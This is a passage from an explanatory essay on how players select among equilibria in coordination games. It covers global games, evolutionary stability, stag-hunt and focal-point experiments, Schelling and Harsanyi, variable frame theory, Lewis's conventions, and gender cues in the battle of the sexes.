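With errors of up to 0.1, the first round of reasoning lowers the boundary from 4 to about 3.85, and it takes eleven rounds to get below 3. A hunter with an estimate of 3 knows that a hare is worth between 2.9 and 3.1 and that her partner's estimate is between 2.8 and 3.2. But he might think that hers could be as high as 3.4, and that she thinks his could be higher still. After enough steps, this chain reaches estimates so high that hare is the better choice whatever anyone else does. If the exact value of h were common knowledge, the chain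 couldn't start and both equilibria would survive.

People rarely reason through eleven rounds, but they may not have to. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) describes a shortcut for large groups. A player estimates the payoffs, treats every possible share of the others choosing the risky action as equally likely, and makes the best choice on that assumption. In a broad class of two-action games, this gives the same choice as the full argument once the errors are small. Morris and Shin apply the method to bank runs and currency crises, where the fear that others will act first can push people into a bad outcome.

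### Rare mistakes in a large population

Evolutionary models select the risk-dominant equilibrium without assuming that players reason in sophisticated ways. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, published the main results in 1993. In a simple version, members of a population repeatedly play the stag hunt with one another. Each round, everyone chooses the best response to what the population did in the previous round, except that each person occasionally makes a mistake.

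In a population of 100 where everyone hunts hare, stag becomes the better choice only if more than three quarters of the population hunts it. The population therefore leaves the hare equilibrium only when about 75 people make a mistake in the same round, whereas about 25 simultaneous mistakes are enough to leave the stag equilibrium. If each person makes a mistake with probability ε, the first event has a probability of roughly ε⁷⁵ and the second of roughly ε²⁵, ignoring factors that matter less as ε shrinks. As mistakes become rarer, the probability of moving to stag therefore falls much faster than the probability of moving to hare. When mistakes are rare enough, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare over a long period. Game theorists call an equilibrium that persists in this way stochastically stable.

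The long run can take a very long time to arrive. With a mistake rate of 1 per cent, the chance that 25 of the 100 hunters make a mistake in the same round is about 1 in 10²⁷. A population that starts by hunting stag would therefore keep doing so for any period that matters to its members.

The result also depends on how mistakes arise. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if mistake rates can vary with the population's current behavior, a suitable pattern of mistakes can make any strict equilibrium the stable one. Suppose the hunters experiment less when things are going well, so that each makes a mistake with probability ε when everyone hunts hare but only ε⁴ when everyone hunts stag. The payoffs are the same, but the probability of leaving the stag equilibrium is now roughly ε¹⁰⁰, compared with ε⁷⁵ for leaving the hare equilibrium, so stag is stochastically stable.

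Changing how players learn can have a similar effect. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates two agents who play a stag hunt repeatedly and learn the payoffs as they play. They reach the better equilibrium when they learn slowly and are prone to mistakes. This doesn't contradict the 1993 results, which concern a large population that knows the payoffs. But it does mean that the assumption that players sometimes make mistakes is too vague to determine which equilibrium they reach.

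### What the matrix leaves out

The global-games argument also depends on details that the original stag hunt doesn't contain. One of them is whether the players share any information about the payoffs. Suppose both hunters hear the same public forecast of what a hare is worth, in addition to their private estimates. Divide all the payoffs by 4 to simplify the numbers, so that hunting stag together pays 1 and a hare pays 0.75. If the uncertainty about the forecast and the private errors both follow normal distributions, a hunter who is undecided between stag and hare puts the value of a hare at some number m that satisfies

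m = Φ(λ(m − y)).

Here y is the forecast and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The right-hand side is the chance that her partner's estimate is lower than hers, which is also the chance that he hunts stag. When the private errors are small, λ is roughly proportional to their standard deviation divided by the variance of the forecast.

If λ is close to 0, the right-hand side is 1/2, and the hunters switch at 0.5, as risk dominance requires. But λ can be large even if both kinds of information are very precise. According to a 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on global games, there is always a single switching point if λ is below √(2π), or about 2.5. Above that value, some forecasts allow several. With a forecast of 0.75, both stag and hare are possible for our hunters once λ exceeds about 8.2.

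The forecast can matter even when there is only one switching point. The lecture shows that when λ is 1, this point can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the forecast. But hunters who value a hare at 0.75 would choose stag only if the forecast were below about 0.08, so a reasonably accurate forecast would still lead them to hunt hare.

It also matters whether the players are uncertain about the same thing. In the global game, both estimate the same value of h, for example by looking around the forest to see how many hares there are. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) also considers hunters whose luck is independent. Suppose a hare is normally worth 3, but each hunter has a separate probability ε of finding one worth more than 4. Hunting stag in normal conditions remains an equilibrium as long as 4(1 − ε) ≥ 3, which means ε is at most 1/4. Van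 Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right kind of uncertainty to assume depends on the context.

With more than two hunters, theories that agree on the two-player game come apart. Suppose n hunters catch the stag only if all of them hunt it, in which case each gets 4. Otherwise the stag hunters get 0, and a hare always pays h. Hunting stag is then worth 4 times the chance that everyone else does, and van Damme and Carlsson compare four theories that in effect estimate this chance differently:

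- Werner Güth's rule treats all the other hunters as a single partner, so the chance is 1/2 however many there are.
- Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance assumes that each of the others independently hunts stag with probability 1 − h/4.
- The resistance dominance of Güth and Kalkofen compares how much doubt each equilibrium can withstand. In this game, it amounts to assuming that each of the others tosses a fair coin.
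- In the global game, any number of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to hunt stag, so the chance that they all do is 1/n.

The table shows the value of a hare at which each theory switches from stag to hare.

| Theory | Two hunters | Three hunters | Ten hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth's rule | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Risk dominance | 2 | 1.53 | 0.70 |
| Global game | 2 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| Resistance dominance | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |

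If three hunters can each get 1.4 from a hare, the first two theories recommend stag and the other two recommend hare. If each hunter follows a different one of these theories, the group will fail to catch the stag, even though all three reasoned from the payoffs alone. Harsanyi and Selten's complete theory adds another answer, because it puts payoff dominance first and selects stag for any h below 4.

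Payoff-based theories also differ on whether a player's earlier choices reveal what she expects. In the battle of the sexes, A gets 2 at Luigi's and 1 at Fabio's. Suppose she could have stayed at home for a certain payoff of 1.5. If she goes out, B might infer that she expects to meet at Luigi's, because only that would give her more than 1.5. Harsanyi and Selten reject this inference. They require the restaurant game to have the same solution however the players reached it. That solution is the mixed equilibrium, which gives A an expected payoff of only 2/3, so B has to conclude that A went out by mistake. As van Damme says, both approaches are coherent but incompatible.

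He also reports a theorem by Henk Norde and colleagues (1996) that limits any selection rule. Each equilibrium of a game can be extended to the only equilibrium of a larger game with additional players. Once those players commit to their parts, the larger game reduces to the original. A rule that selects an equilibrium of the larger game and gives consistent advice for the reduced game must therefore accept every equilibrium of the original.

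All of these rules are meta-norms in Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's sense. To coordinate by one of them, players have to share both the rule and its assumptions about errors, mistakes or initial guesses.

Defenders of these theories can reply that their assumptions are general, so players don't need a separate agreement for each game, as they would if they relied on the names of restaurants. For two players with two actions each, the global-games result holds for a wide range of prior beliefs and error distributions, provided that each action is dominant for some possible payoffs. Morris and Shin add that models with multiple equilibria unrealistically assume that the payoffs are common knowledge and that players are certain of one another's behaviour. On this view, a little private uncertainty makes the model more accurate and isn't a device for getting a particular answer.

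This defence is good in two-player games like the stag hunt, where several independent arguments lead to risk dominance. It is weaker with three or more players, because the rival theories are equally general. Generality also gives no reason to prefer either risk dominance or payoff dominance, because the rule "choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone" is just as general.

### Stag hunts in the laboratory

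Early experiments seemed to favour risk dominance. In 1992, Russell Cooper and colleagues found that when players couldn't communicate, an overwhelming majority chose hare, the safe choice, in a stag hunt where it was risk dominant. Later experiments gave mixed results, so Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled the data from eight earlier experiments with 970 participants in total. The participants couldn't talk before playing and didn't keep the same partner throughout.

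Three of these experiments included a game that is equivalent, after rescaling, to the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. Overall, 60 per cent of players hunted stag in the first round and 56 per cent in the eighth. But groups differed widely. By the eighth round, there was at least one session in which everyone hunted stag and at least one in which nobody did.

Lowering the payoff for hunting stag alone made a large difference. In games equivalent to one where a lone stag hunter gets −1 instead of 0, the share of players hunting stag fell from 41 per cent in the first round to 13 per cent in the eighth. In the only two treatments where stag was risk dominant as well as payoff dominant, about 90 per cent hunted stag at first, and nearly everyone did by the eighth round.

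Because most of the earlier experiments used similar payoffs, Dal Bó and colleagues ran one with 16 stag hunts on the same screen. Participants played all 16 in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Players always earned 90 points each if both hunted stag and 60 if both hunted hare, while the payoffs for a mismatch varied. Stag was risk dominant in half of the games. In the main treatment, the share of participants hunting stag in the final round ranged from 40 to 97 per cent in those eight games, and from 9 to 50 per cent in the other eight.

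Neither rule predicts this pattern well. Payoff dominance implies that everyone should hunt stag in all 16 games, and risk dominance implies a sharp divide between the two halves. The best predictor was how robust the stag equilibrium is to doubt about the partner, which Dal Bó and colleagues measure by the highest probability of the partner hunting hare at which stag is still the best choice. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, this is 1/4. In the new experiment, increasing this probability had little effect when hare was risk dominant and a large effect when stag was. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the results, because participants behaved much the same when paid in a way designed to make them risk neutral.

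Dal Bó and colleagues also gave other participants just one of the 16 games. These participants hunted stag significantly more often than those who saw the same game alongside the other 15, even in a game where hare was risk dominant. Adding three more actions to the single game didn't remove the difference, so a larger payoff matrix alone doesn't account for it. A rule that uses only a game's own payoff matrix can't explain why the surrounding games affect choices.

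Repeated play makes it hard to separate players' first expectations from what they learn. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, avoided this problem by giving participants a list of one-off choices without feedback and asking what they thought others would do. Payoff dominance and risk dominance each had a significant independent effect. Differences in participants' beliefs about others explained the response to risk dominance and most of the response to payoff dominance. Participants therefore seem to have treated both as evidence about what a partner would do, though they did not all draw the same conclusion.

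Players may fail to coordinate even when the two rules select the same equilibrium. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a game with two players and two actions each in which one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant. Only half of the participants chose the action for that equilibrium.

The evidence on global games is also divided. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the experimental support for their predictions as strong, and cites work by Frank Heinemann and colleagues on how people deal with uncertainty about others' choices. But a direct test with stag hunts gave a different result. Groups of eight played 100 rounds, and the value of the safe option changed each round. Taking the risk paid 500 if the partner also took it and 100 otherwise, so risk dominance predicts that players will switch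 to the safe option when it is worth 300, and payoff dominance predicts a switch at 500. Some groups saw the exact value of the safe option, while in others each player saw only a private estimate. Global games theory predicts a switch at 300 with private estimates, but groups in both conditions moved towards 500. Individual switching points with private estimates ranged from 289 to 511, and the exact rule players reported most often was to take the risk whenever the safe option was worth less than 500.

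## Labels and focal points

Rules based on payoffs can't select an equilibrium when every way of matching pays the same. People still match far more often than they would by chance, mostly by using labels. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that game theory should account for this ability, but John Harsanyi argued that a theory of rational play should ignore labels.

### Schelling's puzzles

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gave a series of small puzzles to an informal sample of people. In the best known, two people have to meet in New York City on a certain day but have not agreed on a place or time. More than half of the respondents chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there arrive at Grand Central. When respondents had to write down the same positive whole number as a partner, two-fifths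 wrote 1. In another puzzle, two people could share $100 if their written claims totaled no more than that. Of 40 respondents, 36 claimed $50.

Noon, the number 1 and the even split are focal points because they stand out to both players, and each expects the other to notice. Schelling thought that a focal point needs prominence, which depends on the time, the place and who the players are, and also some kind of uniqueness. In his map puzzles, people who had to find each other went to the crossroads when the map had many houses and one crossroads, but most went to the house when it had many crossroads and one house. Uniqueness matters because even if houses are the most prominent things on a map, two people who each pick one of three houses at random will meet only one time in three.

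Players trying to match each other seem to choose the number 1 for the same reason. Janssen (1997) recounts in his survey *Focal Points* that people who only had to write down a number, with nobody to match, gave a wide variety of answers. There are several favourites, such as 3 and 7, but only one smallest positive whole number. This logic can't explain why most people choose heads over tails, though. Schelling thought that players usually need imagination to find a cue before they can apply logic to it.

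Schelling also concluded that game theorists' advice should serve players at least as well as what they would have done without it. Two people who ignore the names "heads" and "tails" match half the time, while people who have never heard of game theory match more often because most of them say heads. In his view, there is nothing rational about leaving the names out of a theory when both players could have used them.

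### Harsanyi's case for ignoring names

Harsanyi took the opposite position in 1961. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Harsanyi wanted to extend the theory of individual choice with the postulate that rational behaviour in games depends only on the payoffs. The idea has some appeal, because a person choosing alone between two lottery tickets with the same prizes and the same chances has no reason to prefer one for its name. A theory based on payoffs also applies to players nobody has met, whereas anyone who wants to use labels must first find out what the players see and what they know about each other.

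The dispute was originally about bargaining. In *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, Innocenti (2005) describes how Harsanyi and Schelling disagreed over the axiom of symmetry, which Nash had assumed in his 1950 theory of bargaining. The axiom says that if the payoffs do not distinguish two bargainers, both must get the same payoff. Schelling argued for abandoning it in an appendix to his book.

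Both sides would expect two people to split $100 evenly, but Schelling thought people choose the even split because it is simple, which makes it another focal point. One of his puzzles separates this explanation from symmetry. Two people with yearly incomes of $100 and $150 have to pay $25 in tax between them. Each writes down an amount to pay, and if the two amounts add up to less than $25, each has to pay the full $25. This is the same problem as dividing $25, because they could imagine that each has already paid $25 and that they can share a $25 refund. By symmetry, each should pay $12.50. But 7 of the 10 people with the lower income offered $10, and 5 of the 6 with the higher income offered $15, which divides the tax in proportion to income.

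When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people in both roles went back to the even split, even though the incomes hadn't changed. This is hard to explain if, as Harsanyi could have replied, the incomes affect the payoffs because a dollar matters more to the poorer player. Schelling's explanation was that the extra facts drowned out the signal from the incomes, leaving only the cruder signal for equality. The samples were tiny, so the result is only suggestive.

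Schelling also questioned the status of Harsanyi's proposal. If everyone accepted a theorist's method of selecting equilibria, each player would do best to follow it, but the same would be true of a rival method. Myerson adds that players might see such a theorist as claiming authority over them, since political leaders also coordinate people's expectations.

Innocenti concludes that later researchers fully developed only Harsanyi's approach, which Schelling's criticism helped to shape. Myerson found the first published sign of Harsanyi's interest in noncooperative games, in which players can't make binding agreements, in a 1961 footnote where Harsanyi responds to Schelling's criticism by promising to extend his theory to such games. That work eventually led to Harsanyi's 1988 book with Selten, the most ambitious attempt to select equilibria without focal points. Schelling's own idea went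 without a formal theory or a controlled experiment for many years.

### Measuring coordination

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran the first controlled experiments on focal points and reported them in several papers, including *The Nature of Salience* (1994). One group of about 90 people answered a list of open questions. A second group of about the same size answered the same questions but earned money for matching an unknown partner. When asked to name a date, about 6 per cent of the first group wrote 25 December, compared with 44 per cent of the second. The most common number in the first group was 7, with 11 per cent of answers. In the second group it was 1, with 40 per cent, almost exactly what Schelling had found.

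To compare questions, researchers use the coordination index, the probability that two people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. If N people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

On one of Schelling's maps with a single house, eleven people chose the house and four chose four different crossroads. If those fifteen are the whole group, the index is (11 × 10)/(15 × 14), or about 0.52. The four who chose crossroads add nothing to the numerator, because no two of them chose the same one.

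The index depends on how the less popular answers are distributed, as well as on how many people chose the favourite. Suppose ten people choose among four options. If they divide 6, 2, 1 and 1, the index is 32/90, or about 0.36. If they divide 5, 5, 0 and 0, it rises to 40/90, or about 0.44, even though fewer people chose the most popular option. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives the normalised index, which is about 1 when people choose at random and, with four options, 4 when they all agree.

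Janssen gives indices for three open questions in these experiments: 0.80 for naming a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. People who were only asked for an answer agreed much less often.

Mehta and colleagues also wanted to predict which answers people would give, because any answer can be called salient after the results are known. They devised ten games in which two players each assigned every circle on a grid to one of two squares, and both won if their assignments matched. They proposed three rules that players might follow, such as assigning each circle to the nearest square or giving both squares the same number of circles. The rules predicted an answer in eight of the games, and it was the most common answer in seven of those. But players did almost as well in the two games where the rules made no prediction, so they must have used other rules too.

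### Predicting a partner or choosing as a team

An option has primary salience for a player if it is the first to come to mind. It has secondary salience if she expects it to come first to her partner's mind, and chooses it for that reason. Mehta and colleagues distinguish both from what they call Schelling salience, where a player looks for the selection rule most likely to produce a match if both players follow it.

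Level-k theory explains coordination through primary and secondary salience. A level-0 player picks whatever comes to mind, which is primary salience. A level-1 player assumes that her partner is at level 0 and makes the choice most likely to match his, which is secondary salience. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner and copies the level-1 choice, and players at higher levels end up making the same choice. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, except that players at higher levels expect a mixture of partners from the levels below.

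In team reasoning, a player asks what she and her partner should do as a pair, rather than what she should do given her partner's likely choice. She finds the best combination of strategies for the pair and plays her part in it. This also gives her a reason to choose the match that pays both players more, which best responses alone do not provide. But she needs some confidence that her partner reasons the same way, and team reasoning requires giving up the usual assumption that rational people choose as individuals.

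For example, suppose two players have to match on one of three sports cars or a tractor. Asked to pick a favourite, 40 per cent of people would choose the first sports car, 30 per cent the second, 25 per cent the third and 5 per cent the tractor. A level-1 player chooses the first sports car, because it gives her a 40 per cent chance of matching a level-0 partner. Players at higher levels do the same. A team reasoner notices that the rule "choose a sports car" would leave the pair with three options, while "choose the odd one out" leaves only one, so she chooses the tractor.

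Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested these explanations in two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Each had 14 multiple-choice questions. Aharon and colleagues, who later put the same questions to language models, report around 50 participants. Some participants picked an option, some guessed what another participant had picked, and some tried to coordinate with a partner. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, participants trying to coordinate should mostly choose the same options as those guessing. Team reasoning allows those trying to coordinate to choose an option that few people pick and few expect others to pick.

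The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Aharon and colleagues used a language model to sort the human answers by type and found a similar change in the Amsterdam data. Participants there often chose extreme options, such as the largest or the first, when picking or guessing. When coordinating, they chose other kinds of option more, and their answers matched more often. Bardsley and colleagues also asked participants how they had made their choices, and concluded that people reason differently in different contexts. This makes answers to a new question difficult to predict, because a researcher would need to know which kind of reasoning it will prompt.

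### Choosing by description

In the simplest case, whether players choose the odd one out depends only on how they can describe their options. Suppose two players try to choose the same ball from three red balls and one blue one. They can't see each other, and the balls are in no particular order. Neither player can tell the red balls apart in a way that the other would recognise, so each has three plans: take the blue ball, take a red ball at random, or take any ball at random. The table shows the chance of a match for each pair of plans.

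| | Partner takes the blue ball | Partner takes a red ball | Partner takes any ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the blue ball** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Take a red ball** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| **Take any ball** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each plan is a best response to itself, so the game still has several equilibria. But only one of them guarantees a match, because "the blue ball" describes one object and "a red ball" describes three. Neither player has to like blue, and if the colours were reversed, both would choose the single red ball by the same reasoning.

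Picking the odd one out doesn't work with two objects, because each is then the odd one out. The philosopher David Gauthier faced this problem in 1975, in the first attempt at a formal theory of focal points. In his example, two people want to meet at one of two London stations, Marylebone or St Pancras. One is coming from Leicester, and more trains from there go to St Pancras, so that station stands out. Gauthier argued that each player can either seek the salient station or ignore salience and choose at random. If meeting is worth 5 to each, both get 5 if they both seek the salient station and an average of 2.5 if either chooses at random, so both should go to St Pancras.

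Margaret Gilbert replied in 1989 that anyone who can think of seeking the salient station can also think of seeking the other one. With that option included, both players also get 5 if they both go to Marylebone, so the two options are tied again. Players who go to St Pancras are relying on others to follow salience rather than avoid it. Travellers from Leicester almost certainly do follow it, but the payoffs don't imply that they will.

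Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory, from 1993, allows for players noticing different things. Janssen illustrates it with ten wooden blocks, two yellow and eight red. One red block has a wavy grain, and all the other blocks have a straight grain. Everyone sees the colours, but each player notices the grain only with probability v, which Bacharach calls its availability.

A player who sees only the colours takes one of the yellow blocks at random, because two players who do this match half the time, compared with one time in eight for the red blocks. A player who has also noticed the grain can instead take the only wavy block. If everyone who notices the grain does this, she matches with probability v, the probability that her partner has noticed it too. If they all take a yellow block, she matches with probability 1/2. Bacharach assumes that players choose the better of these two equilibria,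 so she takes the wavy block if v is above 1/2 and a yellow one if it is below.

The better plan for players who notice the grain can still reduce how often players match overall. Suppose each player independently notices the grain with probability v = 0.6. Both notice it 36 per cent of the time, and then they always match. Both miss it 16 per cent of the time, and then they match in half the cases. If only one notices it, they never match. They therefore match 44 per cent of the time in total, compared with 50 per cent if everyone took a yellow block. The wavy grain increases the overall rate only if v is above 2/3.

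Players might also choose the odd object without reasoning as a team. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) tests team reasoning against what it calls a less exotic explanation, that each player makes the best response to a partner who chooses at random. In the game with four balls, suppose the partner is equally likely to choose "the blue ball" or "a red ball". Taking the blue ball then matches half the time, and taking a particular red ball matches only one time in six. But if the partner chooses at random among the balls rather than the descriptions, every ball gives the same chance of a match. This explanation therefore also depends on how players describe their options.

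### When players don't share a description

Janssen proved in 1995, in a more general version of Bacharach's theory, that players who use the attributes they notice almost always do better than players who choose at random among all the objects. But a player who notices the wavy grain will fail to match a partner who has missed it. Two players who both notice it can also fail, if one thinks her partner has probably seen it and the other doubts it. Sugden's 1995 theory gives each player a private description of the options, and whether the players can be sure of matching depends on how closely their descriptions are correlated.

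Players may also lack the knowledge that makes an option prominent. Schelling observed that most people lost in a circular area would go to its centre, but only someone trained in mathematics would think of the centre of gravity of an irregularly shaped area. Similarly, a visitor who had never heard of Grand Central Station could fail to meet the respondents from New Haven even with perfect reasoning.

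More labels can make coordination harder when they suggest different answers, as the additional facts did in the tax puzzle. Having fewer options can also make people match less often. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden tested 16 categories and found that participants who could name anything in a category matched more often than those who had to choose from a short list, such as five car manufacturers. They then identified the general rules people were using, such as choosing the odd one out or the most typical example. Each rule would have produced more matches with a short list if everyone had used it, but people tended to use different rules with a list than without one. The number of options therefore mattered less than which rule people thought of when they saw the options.

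Variable frame theory can accommodate failures like these, perhaps too easily. Someone who chose the wavy block may have thought it very noticeable, while someone who chose a yellow block may have thought the wavy one hard to notice. Janssen points out that researchers can rationalise almost any choice this way unless they measure availability separately. Bernasconi and Bacharach tried to do so in 1997, using earlier experiments to estimate how likely players were to notice each feature.

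### Is uniqueness part of the game?

The rule "choose the unique option" passes the renaming test because it doesn't mention any label, and the payoffs alone are enough for it to pick out the 0.9 lever. But all four balls are worth the same, so applying this endogenous rule to them requires exogenous information, namely their colours.

A modeller could make the colours endogenous by including them in what the players observe, just as she could include yesterday's pull of a lever. The players would still have to agree that colour is the feature that matters. If one of the red balls were larger than the rest, the rule of choosing the unique ball would select the blue ball by colour and the large red ball by size, and the players would need some other reason to prefer one.

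The number 1 is a less clear-cut case, because it is the smallest positive whole number whatever the players' culture. But the order of the numbers is still exogenous information, shared by practically everyone who can count, because the payoffs of the matching game don't depend on it. If the players chose among identical buttons instead, the payoffs would be the same, but there would be no smallest button to choose.

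Even when the payoffs make an option unique, people don't always choose it. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) studies games with three equilibria, two of which differ only in name. The third is always the best choice for a team, because the players can't tell the other two apart. Participants were more likely to reason this way when the third equilibrium divided the payoffs more equally than the others did, and less likely to when both players would have earned more from either of the other two. Coordinating on the 0.9 lever likewise pays both players less than coordinating on any other lever.

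## Facts about the players, shared history and outside signals

The people who answered Schelling's puzzles faced each problem for the first time, with a partner they knew almost nothing about. Most everyday coordination problems recur, so people can do what worked last time. They can also use what they know about each other or respond to an event that everyone sees, such as a traffic light turning red. Any of these can lead people to the same equilibrium without changing anybody's payoffs.

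### Convention and precedent

Local phone calls in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off without warning after three minutes. One speaker then had to call back while the other waited, and by custom the original caller did so. David Lewis used this custom from his home town as an example in his 1969 book.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in behavior in a recurring situation that everyone follows and expects everyone else to follow. People have roughly the same preferences over possible outcomes, and as long as nearly everyone conforms, each person wants everyone to. There must also be another regularity that people would have wanted everyone to follow if nearly everyone had followed it instead. In Oberlin, the person who received the call could have been the one to call back. Lewis required all of this to be common knowledge, though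 he later allowed for occasional exceptions.

Following a convention is a best response if the others follow it, but a player still needs a reason to expect that they will do today what they did yesterday. Lewis argued that precedent provides this reason because it is a kind of salience. An equilibrium stands out because the players reached it last time, and people tend to repeat what worked unless they have a strong reason not to. Even someone without this tendency may expect others to have it, or think that they expect it of her. Past conformity therefore leads people to expect more of it and to conform themselves, which explains why a convention lasts but doesn't explain how it began.

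Sugden points out in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* that Lewis's argument for repeating a success relies on an empirical claim about what people tend to do. Lewis didn't try to prove that repeating a success is rational. Margaret Gilbert objects to relying on salience because others may not follow it. Her objection seems stronger for a new problem than for precedent, because someone who has seen her neighbours conform a hundred times has evidence about them as well as a guess about what they will notice.

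A player who relies on precedent also has to know what would count as doing the same again. *The Ambiguity of Precedent* (2012) quotes an example of Lewis's in which I phoned you yesterday, the line went dead, and I called back. Today you phoned me, and the line has gone dead again. If the precedent is that I call back, I should do so, but if it is that the original caller calls back, I should wait. Lewis thought that people can use precedents because they mostly notice the same analogies and ignore the rest. These shared habits of comparison are themselves exogenous information. Sugden gives the example of two cars approaching a crossroads, where the driver who will arrive first keeps going in some places, while in others priority goes to the driver on the bigger road or the one coming from the right. A visitor may understand the danger of a crash and still struggle to work out which rule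 local drivers follow.

Lewis's definition of a convention excludes some stable habits. In the stag hunt, a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever her partner does, so she has no reason to want him to hunt hare too. The philosopher Seumas Miller pointed out that hunting hare therefore can't be a convention in Lewis's sense. Hunting stag doesn't qualify either, because Lewis requires a convention to have an alternative that could also have been a convention. Miller thought hunting stag obviously could be a convention, and that Lewis was wrong to require an alternative.

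### Can a group get stuck?

Groups settle into playing safe. In 1991, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups repeatedly play a stag hunt with several options, and announced the median choice after each round. In every group, the first round's median remained the median to the end. The researchers concluded that a historical accident determined which equilibrium each group reached.

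Al-Ubaydli (2011), in *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?*, suspected that a cautious group will tend to play safe in both the first round and later ones, even if the first round has no influence on the second. To separate the effect of the players' caution from the effect of precedent, he assigned precedents at random.

Seven players chose between a safe option and a risky one that paid more if most of the group chose it. They learned the median choice after each round. After two rounds, one player dropped out and the other six split into two groups of three for a final round. In another version, whose rules everyone knew, four of the seven players were computers. The computers all made the same random choice in the first round and repeated it in the second. Because they outnumbered the humans, their choice set the precedent. They then dropped out, and the three humans played the last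 round together.

| Source of the precedent | Groups that kept a good precedent | Groups that kept a poor precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The players' own choices | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The computers' random choice | 9 of 9 | 3 of 10 |

When the precedents came from the players' own earlier rounds, they seemed to fully determine the final outcome. With random precedents, a good start raised the chance of a good final round only from 70 to 100 per cent, and with so few groups the p-value was 8 per cent. Al-Ubaydli also measured participants' attitudes to risk on a scale where 1 means indifference to risk and lower numbers mean more caution. In the all-human sessions, those who played safe in the first round averaged 0.52, compared with 0.67 for those who took the risk.

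Caution may explain only part of the difference between the two versions. A poor precedent set by human players is also evidence that people are likely to play safe in the next round. A precedent set by the computers gave participants little evidence of this, because all the humans had gone along with the majority in the second round. Al-Ubaydli acknowledges that knowing about the computers could have changed how people chose. Either way, a group in a poor equilibrium may be easier to move than its record suggests, if its members can attribute that record to something other than their own preferences.

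Some groups also find it harder than others to establish a good precedent. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* describes an experiment in which 122 high-caste and low-caste men in ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, India, played a coordination game repeatedly in pairs. Most low-caste pairs quickly established an efficient convention, as American students had in earlier experiments, but most high-caste pairs did not, according to Ideas for India's *Learning to cooperate in a culture of honour* (2019). The researchers explain that cultures differ in whether people treat a loss caused by a partner's choice as bad luck or as an insult, which can start a quarrel.

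### Who the partner is

Players who have no shared history may still know something about each other. In Håkan Holm's *Gender Based Focal Points* (2000), participants played a battle of the sexes knowing only that their partner was a student and whether the partner was a man or a woman. Holm gives the detailed figures in a companion paper, *Sex Discrimination or Paranoia?*, which covers 145 students in Sweden and 164 in the United States. Each pair had $100 to share, or 500 kronor in Sweden. Each player asked for 60 or 40 per cent, and both got nothing unless their requests added up to 100 per cent.

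The table shows how often each group asked for the larger share and what its members would earn on average given those frequencies. The Swedish amounts are also expressed out of $100.

| | Sweden: asked for 60 | Sweden: average earnings | US: asked for 60 | US: average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women facing women | 66.7% | $22.3 | 47.5% | $24.9 |
| Women facing men | 35.3% | $24.4 | 20.6% | $22.5 |
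| Men facing men | 51.9% | $25.0 | 50.0% | $25.0 |
| Men facing women | 68.3% | $31.0 | 52.3% | $28.8 |

Two players who ask for the larger share equally often can coordinate at most half the time. Swedish pairs of a man and a woman coordinated about 55 per cent of the time, because the men tended to ask for the larger share (60) and the women for the smaller (40). Given how often the men asked for 60, asking for 40 earned the women about $27 on average, compared with about $19 for asking for 60. But men got most of the benefit, earning $6 more when paired with a woman than with a man, while women earned only about $2 more when paired with a man than with a woman.

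Two women could not use the cue to coordinate, because it did not distinguish their roles. Swedish women asked for the larger share more often when facing another woman, so these pairs coordinated only about 44 per cent of the time.

American women gave way to men even more often than Swedish women did, but American men treated men and women almost alike. The women would have earned about $29 on average by asking for 60, compared with $21 by asking for 40. The men could also have earned more, about $48, by always asking a woman for 60. Holm describes the women's low earnings as a cost of paranoia, because the women played as if their gender mattered to the men when it did not.

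Schelling conjectured that players will accept the smaller share if a useful cue points to that outcome and they would lose much more by failing to coordinate. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* cites Holm's result in support, along with evidence that describing one player as the first mover works as a cue in the same way. An arrangement like this can last even if the people who get less resent it, because none of them can gain by refusing alone.

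Later studies raise doubts about whether gender works mainly as a coordination device. Adriani, Pompeo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Gender Effects in the Battle of the Sexes*, ran a similar game online with 1,676 people in India and Norway and asked them what they expected their partner to do. Indian women without a university education were about 20 percentage points more likely to press for the larger payoff when paired with a woman than with a man. In Norway, only highly educated men treated women and men differently, and they were more likely to press for the larger payoff when paired with a man. Participants who expected their partner to press were much less likely to press themselves, but controlling for these expectations hardly changed the gender effects.

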